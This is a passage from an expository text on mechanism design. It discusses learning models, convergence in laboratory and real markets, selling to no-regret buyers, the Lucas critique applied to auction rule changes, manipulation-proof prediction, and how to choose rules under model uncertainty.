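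Healy's simple learning model predicted most of this. In the model, players expect others to send the average of their last five messages and choose a best response to that. It was more accurate overall than the equilibrium forecast, mainly because it also worked for groups that never settled. When behaviour did settle, it was usually near an equilibrium, so a designer can look for a good equilibrium and then check whether players with short memories would reach it.

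The designer may have to give something up to get stability. Healy reports a proof that mechanisms of Walker's type, which charge each person according to how much they value an extra unit, must be unstable for some preferences. But a stable version exists if people's preferences have a simple enough form.

### A learning model built for design

Supermodularity tells a designer that people will converge, but not how fast. In *A behavioral model for mechanism design* (2011), Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard developed a model to predict the speed, which they call individual evolutionary learning. Each simulated player keeps a collection of possible messages, 200 in the version that Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, describe. After every round, she updates it as follows:

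1. She experiments. Each message has a 3.3% chance of being swapped for a random one, usually close to the original.
2. She compares. To fill each place in her new collection, she draws two messages at random from the old one and keeps whichever would have earned more in the last round.
3. She chooses. She picks her next message at random from the new collection, favouring those that would have earned more.

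The player keeps a collection of possible messages. Those that would have done well in several rounds gain copies, and poor ones disappear. Because one unusual round doesn't replace the whole collection, she overreacts less than someone who always responds to the last round. She also tests new messages in her head before using them, so frequent experiments rarely disrupt play.

The table shows how many rounds five simulated players took, on average over 1,000 runs, until all their messages were within 0.1 of the equilibrium for the first time.

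| Penalty γ | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1 |
| 30 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 10.6 |
| 80 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 14.8 |
| 180 | 40.0 |
| 260 | 72.8 |

With these preferences, the mechanism is supermodular from γ = 80, and another standard condition guarantees convergence when γ is above 30. The simulated players converged even at γ = 10, where neither condition holds, and converged fastest at 50. Very large penalties slowed them down because players quickly matched the others' average, usually at the wrong number. A player who then moved towards the equilibrium on her own lost more in penalties than she gained from the move.

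Arifovic and Ledyard tested these predictions on students at Caltech. The students also converged, and their convergence times followed the same U-shaped pattern. They converged a little faster than the simulated players but were slightly less efficient and more likely to leave equilibrium after reaching it. At γ = 50 and γ = 100, the differences were very small. The model therefore gives the designer a reason to choose a penalty near 50, whereas equilibrium theory gives no guidance on this choice.

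Larger groups need a larger penalty. With 100 simulated players and γ raised to 1,000, in proportion to group size, convergence took 15.4 rounds. The experiments described here all used groups of five, so they did not test this prediction. There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because as the group and the penalty grow together, a player gains less and less from choosing her best message instead of copying the average. People who find the calculation tiresome may not bother with it.

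The learning model still needs an assumption about the first round. Arifovic and Ledyard tried starting with random messages and with messages a level-1 player would send, which do well against random play. The level-1 start better fitted their own students, who had a calculator for trying out messages before play began. The random start better fitted an earlier experiment without a calculator. A designer can thus use a model of first-time play for the first round and a learning model for the rest.

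Anufriev and colleagues also tested the model on the repeated number-guessing game, without refitting it to the new data. It reproduced the main differences between versions of the game. When they started it from people's actual first guesses, it also fitted later rounds better than the rival learning models in most versions. They suggest using the model to try out new designs before an experiment or instead of one.

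### How long does learning take?

The feedback people receive can matter as much as the rules. In an experiment by Duffy and Hopkins (2004), players repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that was profitable only if few others did. In equilibrium, some players always enter and the rest always stay out. Players with minimal information began to approach this outcome only after close to 100 rounds, while those who could see what each of the others had done reached it relatively quickly. In Smith's double auction, traders heard every offer and needed only a few rounds to reach equilibrium.

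Markets outside the laboratory can take years to settle. Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes (2018) studied the first six years of a British market in which power stations are paid to stand ready to adjust their output at short notice. Prices took more than three years to reach a stable level consistent with equilibrium. Until then, models of learning predicted the companies' bids better than equilibrium did.

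A designer should count the results a mechanism produces before participants reach equilibrium. If a market takes three years to settle and the government expects to replace its rules after ten, nearly a third of the results will come from people who are still learning. A mechanism with a slightly worse equilibrium could easily be better overall if people reach it in a month.

### Selling to a buyer who learns from her payoffs

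Instead of modelling exactly how people learn, a designer can assume only that they learn reasonably well. Computer scientists measure this by regret. After T rounds, a player's regret is

(total payoff of the best single action) − (her actual total payoff),

where the first term is what she would have earned by choosing that action in every round. She is a no-regret learner if her regret divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Many standard algorithms guarantee this whatever the other players do, even in games where play never settles down.

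A no-regret learner can still be easy to exploit. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), by Mark Braverman and colleagues, considers a seller who knows that a buyer is "mean-based", meaning she almost always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

For a simple example of the danger, suppose a seller holds 1,000 auctions with one buyer, whose value for the item is $10 in half of them and $30 in the rest, in a random order. The buyer decides whether to bid before she learns the price, and for each value she keeps a running total of what bidding has earned her. If the seller always charged the same price, he could earn at most $15,000, by charging $30.

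Suppose he instead gives the item away in the first 900 auctions and charges $300 in the last 100:

- When her value is $30, she gains $13,500 from 450 free items. She then loses $270 each time she buys, but her total stays positive until the very end, so she buys 50 times and pays $15,000.
- When her value is $10, she gains $4,500 from 450 free items. She then loses $290 each time, so she stops after 16 purchases, for which she pays $4,800.

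The seller earns $19,800, almost all of the $20,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. Yet the buyer has almost no regret, because she would have earned nothing overall if she had bid every time she valued the item at $30, or if she had never bid.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can get arbitrarily close to the buyer's full value in this way, given enough rounds. The same rules work for any distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller doesn't need to know which algorithm the buyers use.

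People would probably stop buying as soon as they saw a price of $300, so the result is more a warning about bidding software than a prediction of human behaviour. When her value was $30, the buyer would have done better to bid as she did when it was $10. She would have stopped after 16 expensive purchases and kept $9,180. Braverman and colleagues suggest that a better algorithm would also avoid this kind of regret, a requirement similar to incentive compatibility. It would compare the buyer's results with what she would have earned by acting as if she had a different value.

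### Learning from a shared history

In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020), Camara, Hartline and Johnsen use regret for the opposite purpose, to help a designer who doesn't know what a participant believes. A typical case is an employer who sets a salesman's commission each month before either of them knows how strong demand will be. The standard approach assumes that the two have a common prior about demand. Camara and colleagues assume instead that both see each month's demand afterward and can learn from this record. Camara (2022) describes this in *Complexity in Economic Theory* as replacing common knowledge with "common history".

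Assuming that a salesman has little ordinary regret is not enough, because he could still respond to commissions in ways the employer can't predict. Camara and colleagues therefore start from a stricter measure called internal regret. A salesman has internal regret if he would have done better by replacing one action with another every time he took it, for example by visiting new customers in all the months when he phoned old ones. The researchers use a version that also accounts for how he would have responded to other commissions.

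If the salesman has little regret of this kind, the employer can use past data to set commissions that perform about as well over time as natural benchmarks. The guarantee requires no assumption about what drives demand, which may change from month to month without a stable pattern. But it holds only if the two interact many times and the salesman learns from past data about as well as the employer does.

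Camara also studies a designer who chooses rules only once, after she and the participant have seen the same limited sample of data. The participant may not be able to work out their best response to complicated rules from a small sample, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Camara proposes that the designer penalise this kind of complexity when choosing rules, so that she favours simpler rules when she has little data.

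## Does a forecast of behaviour still hold after the rules change?

People who learn as they play have to relearn when the rules change. The strongest objection to designing rules from forecasts is therefore that the designer's data come from people responding to the old rules, and they may choose differently under new ones.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) is the classic statement of this objection. Economists who advised governments fitted equations to past data on spending, investment and prices, then used the equations to simulate new policies. Lucas objected that the equations summarised decisions people had made under the old policies. If people do what is best for them given the policy they face, a new policy will change their decisions, and the old equations will no longer describe what they do.

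One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that companies would expect any change to be permanent. But governments often introduce a credit temporarily, to encourage investment in a recession. A temporary credit gives companies an extra reason to buy at once, because equipment will cost them more after the credit ends. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year on average and returns after an average of five. Introducing it would increase the amount of equipment companies want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

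Equations like these could still forecast the next few months well. Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

Lucas did think economists could forecast responses to a lasting policy that people know about and understand. He said that governments that want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". Mechanism designers usually do this, since they have to announce the rules of an auction before anyone can bid. But they still need a model of how people choose, because a record of past choices is not enough.

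### A bidding habit under new rules

Suppose a seller has held many first-price auctions, each with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. There was no reserve price, and everyone bid half their value. He is now considering a reserve price of 0.5, and can forecast the bids in at least three ways:

- Bidders keep their habit of bidding half their value. Nobody bids more than 0.5, so he sells nothing and earns nothing.
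- Bidders are at level 1 and expect a random rival bid between 0 and 1. They would like to bid half their value, but that is now too low, so everyone with a value above 0.5 bids exactly 0.5. He earns 0.375 on average.
- Bidders reach the new equilibrium, in which someone with a value v above 0.5 bids v/2 + 1/(8v). He earns 0.417 on average.

The seller earns 0.333 without a reserve price, so the reserve sharply lowers his revenue under the first forecast and raises it under the other two. All three models fit the old bids perfectly, so more data from the old auctions could not help him tell which one is right.

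Real bidders carry habits from one auction to another, at least for a while. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction often decides which advertisement appears. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) studied website owners who switched from second-price to first-price auctions in four waves between 2017 and 2020. Prices jumped by 25% to 70% relative to prices at websites that did not switch at the same time.

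Jumps of this size would make sense if many advertisers kept bidding close to their full values. With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average price would rise by 50%, from 1/2 to 3/4, if they all kept bidding their full values. In equilibrium it would stay at 1/2.

After the three later switches, the price increase tended to fade over the next 30 to 60 days. The evidence is mixed, because the size of the fall depended on the statistical method, and one method found no significant increase after the last switch. In three of the four waves, prices rose less for advertisers who used the auction platform's own bidding software, which suggests it adapted better than other software. A forecast based on old bidding habits would have been roughly right for the first few weeks, but an equilibrium forecast would have been better later.

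### Picking the rule that a model overrates

A designer who uses a model to search for the best rule can overestimate how well that rule will perform, even if the model is right on average. Suppose she compares 100 new rules, each of which would really earn $100, and her model estimates each rule's earnings with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about $125 on average, so if she adopts that rule, she will typically earn about $25 less than she expects.

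The problem gets worse the more rules she searches. The highest estimate averages about $115 with 10 rules and $139 with 10,000. She is in the same position as an oil company that wins a drilling site because its estimate was the most optimistic.

This can lead her to replace her current rule with a worse one. If she knows from long experience that the existing rule earns $105, she will almost certainly abandon it for a new one that earns $100.

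She can correct for this by discounting high estimates. Suppose the new rules' true values also have a standard deviation of $10, around an average of $100. Half of the variation in her estimates then comes from real differences and half from error, so she should believe only half of the amount by which an estimate exceeds $100. The best of 100 estimates will average about $135, and the rule behind it will earn about $118, so searching is still worthwhile.

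Running more simulations of each rule removes the effects of chance but not the differences between simulated and real people.

### Changing the rules by changing behaviour

If a designer keeps adjusting the rules in response to what people do, people have a reason to act in ways that will get them better rules. Suppose a seller holds two second-price auctions, and the only bidder values each item at $100. The reserve price is $20 in the first auction, and the seller will set the reserve in the second equal to her bid in the first. If she bids $100 in the first auction, she pays $20 for the first item and $100 for the second, and gains $80 in total. If she bids $20, she pays $20 both times and gains $160, so the two auctions together are not strategy-proof even though each one is by itself.

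Online advertisers had a similar worry. Goke and colleagues report that some website owners used software that adjusted reserve prices in real time. Advertisers feared that it was pushing reserves up towards the highest bid, and some suspected that it was using the submitted bids to do so. First-price auctions seemed more transparent, which is one reason the industry adopted them.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this kind of behaviour in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some lenders there use records of people's phone use to decide how much to lend them, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built an app that predicted people's characteristics from their phone use, and offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a high income. When participants learned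 how the app made its predictions, the performance of standard prediction methods fell by 23% on average.

The researchers also developed a method that anticipates manipulation. They first tested how hard particular habits were to change by paying people to change them. Outgoing messages and calls, for example, were easier to manipulate than incoming ones.

In a simple version of their model, the app pays β for each additional text message, and it costs a person cm²/2 to send m more texts than usual, so she will send β/c more. If c were the same for everyone, the designer could subtract this amount. But c differs between people, so the number of texts becomes a less reliable sign of income. The method therefore relies less on habits that are easy to change, and revealing the rule reduced its performance by only about 8%.

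Two common alternatives are to keep the rule secret and to refit the model whenever behaviour changes. Secrecy is rarely possible in mechanism design because participants need to know the rules. Refitting converged slowly or not at all in some of the researchers' simulations.

The danger depends on how much influence each participant has. One taxpayer among millions can hardly affect future tax rates, but a large company that bids for the same advertising space every day may strongly influence the reserve price for that space.

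### Equilibrium forecasts can fail too

A designer who assumes equilibrium is also forecasting behaviour, usually from old data. For example, she may need to infer bidders' values from their bids. Suppose two bidders in first-price auctions have values uniform between 0 and 1 and bid 60% of them. If she assumes they are in equilibrium, where each would bid half their value, she will double each bid and conclude that values go up to 1.2. She will then expect a second-price auction to earn 0.4 on average, but it will earn only 0.333 if people bid truthfully.

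Lucas argued that people have reason to change their behaviour when the rules change, but that doesn't guarantee they will find the new equilibrium. The advertisers apparently took weeks to adjust, and some may have taken longer. Miguel Alcobendas and Robert Zeithammer, whom Goke and colleagues cite, studied a single website and found that bids for about half of the advertisements they analysed were still too high three months after a switch.

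A designer can therefore accept the Lucas critique without assuming equilibrium. She needs a model in which behaviour depends on the rules, as it does in models of limited reasoning. In the reserve price example, level-1 bidders raise their bids to the reserve even though they misjudge their rivals. The seller earns 0.375 from them, much closer to the equilibrium revenue of 0.417 than to the zero he would expect if they kept bidding as before. These models can also fail, for instance if a new rule changes what people imagine an unthinking player would do.

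### Do theories transfer better than fitted curves?

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different models predict behaviour in new settings. It uses data on individual choices, which are simpler than games, from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier studies. Each participant had stated what guaranteed sum of money they valued as much as a particular lottery.

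The researchers compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory describes people's attitude to risk with a single number. Prospect theory uses up to four numbers, and can describe people who give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on the lotteries most similar to the one it is predicting for.

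When the researchers trained and tested the models on different answers from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, as prospect theory's errors were on average 6% larger than the random forest's.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error any model achieved when fitted to the test group itself. In an earlier version of the study, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) report that the middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Machine learning often transferred well, but when it failed, its relative errors were much larger than those of prospect theory.

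The machine learning methods had more trouble with new lotteries than with new people, so their errors can't come only from having learned the quirks of one group. One of the studies had asked people in 30 countries about nearly the same 28 lotteries. When the researchers trained the models in one country and tested them in another, all the methods had about the same errors. The economic theories did much better than machine learning when the researchers trained the models on one lottery and tested them on another.

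In the researchers' example, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer will predict $3 for every lottery. An analyst using expected utility theory can use the same answer to estimate how much people dislike risk. The theory then predicts that people will value a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise pays $10, at just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although this lottery always pays at least $10.

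New rules are more like new lotteries than new people, because people face choices that are not in the data. This favours models that include some theory of how people choose. However, the study did not test games, and the economic theories' advantage shrank when the models were trained on three groups instead of one. A designer can also combine economic theory with machine learning. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. It predicted the prices of financial options much better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data.

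A designer can test whether her model transfers by fitting it to behaviour under some rules and using it to predict behaviour under others. For example, she could fit it to Kagel and Levin's first-price and second-price auctions and check whether it predicts that people bid above their values in third-price auctions. This test is harder than predicting behaviour in new games of the same kind, which Wright and Leyton-Brown's models did.

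Andrews and colleagues can also calculate a range that will, with a chosen probability, contain a model's error in a new setting. The basic version of their method assumes that the new setting is, in effect, a random draw from the same population as the old ones. They warn that the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet this condition. A more general version allows the new setting to differ systematically from the old ones, but the designer must know how much it differs, or at least the most it could differ. She could also use the basic version if she had data from before and after each of many similar rule changes.

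### Choosing a rule when several models might be right

A designer who can't tell which model is right can look for a rule that does reasonably well under all of them. The seller in the earlier example might also consider a lower reserve price. The table shows his average revenue.

| How people bid | No reserve | Reserve of 0.25 | Reserve of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half their value, as before | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0 |
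| Level 1 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.375 |
| New equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.417 |

If the seller wants the best result in the worst case, he should set no reserve price. Minimax regret instead favours the reserve that minimises the most he could lose by not knowing the right model. With no reserve, he could lose up to 0.083, because he would miss the equilibrium revenue of 0.417. With a reserve of 0.5, he could lose 0.333. A reserve of 0.25 is best by this standard, because he would never lose more than 0.042.

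Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, mostly uses minimax regret because the worst-case criterion can be so pessimistic that the evidence has no effect on the choice. Under either criterion, though, the choice depends on which models the designer takes seriously. People who would gladly pay 0.5 for a painting are unlikely to keep bidding less than an announced reserve of 0.5. If the seller rules out the model in which they do, a reserve of 0.5 is best under both remaining models.

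Manski argues that we should judge a model by how well the decisions it leads to perform in every situation we consider possible, including those the model rules out. By this standard, the seller doesn't need to know whether bidders are at level 1 or in equilibrium, because he should set the same reserve in both cases. The habit model fits the old bids perfectly, but a seller who trusted it would set no reserve and could lose 0.083 per auction.

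The seller could avoid most of these difficulties by using a second-price auction. Bidding one's value is then a dominant strategy whatever the reserve price, so a new reserve gives bidders no reason to change their bids. If they have been bidding truthfully, the seller can use their old bids to calculate what each reserve would have earned. With two bidders and uniform values, a reserve of 0.5 earns 0.417, the same as in the equilibrium of the first-price auction.

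The Lucas critique is therefore much less of a problem for a designer who considers only strategy-proof rules. She can still pick a rule that looks better in her data than it really is, especially if she has few bids and many candidate rules. And people may stop bidding truthfully if their bids affect future reserve prices, as the example of the two linked auctions shows.

### Trying out the new rules

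A designer can also introduce new rules in stages and observe the effects. Because website owners switched to first-price auctions at different times, Goke and colleagues could separate the effect of the switch from other changes in the market. But a trial of only two or three weeks would have been misleading about the long-term effect on prices. Participants may also respond differently to a trial than to a permanent change, just as companies respond differently to temporary and permanent tax credits. For example, a company that expects the old auction to return next month has little reason to rewrite its bidding software.

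Experiments are particularly useful when theory favours extreme rules. *The human side of mechanism design* (McFadden, 2009) gives the example of tax audits. Suppose the authorities audit a taxpayer with probability p, and anyone they catch must pay the missing tax plus a penalty of γ times that amount. A rational taxpayer who dislikes risk will not cheat if γ is greater than (1 − p)/p. Since audits are expensive, the authorities might be tempted to make them very rare and the penalty enormous. With an audit rate of 1%, the penalty would have to be 99 times the missing tax.

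People often misjudge very small probabilities, so a small chance of an audit might not deter taxpayers from cheating. McFadden suggests varying audit rates and penalties experimentally to see how taxpayers respond. He also proposes that designers judge a mechanism partly by how well it tolerates human error.

After a trial, researchers often recommend a new policy only if it does better than the old one by a statistically significant margin. Manski reports that he and Aleksey Tetenov compared this approach with choosing whichever option did better on average. In a trial with 145 people per option, where each person either succeeds or fails, the significance test can lower the expected success rate by up to 5 percentage points compared with the better option. Choosing the higher average lowers it by at most about 1 point. The significance test does worse because it is designed mainly to avoid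 adopting a bad new policy, so it often rejects good ones.

This calculation assumes that the policy one person faces doesn't affect anyone else's result. Bidders in the same auction do affect each other, so a designer who compares two auctions should assign whole markets to each set of rules and count each market as one observation. She will then need many more participants to learn as much.
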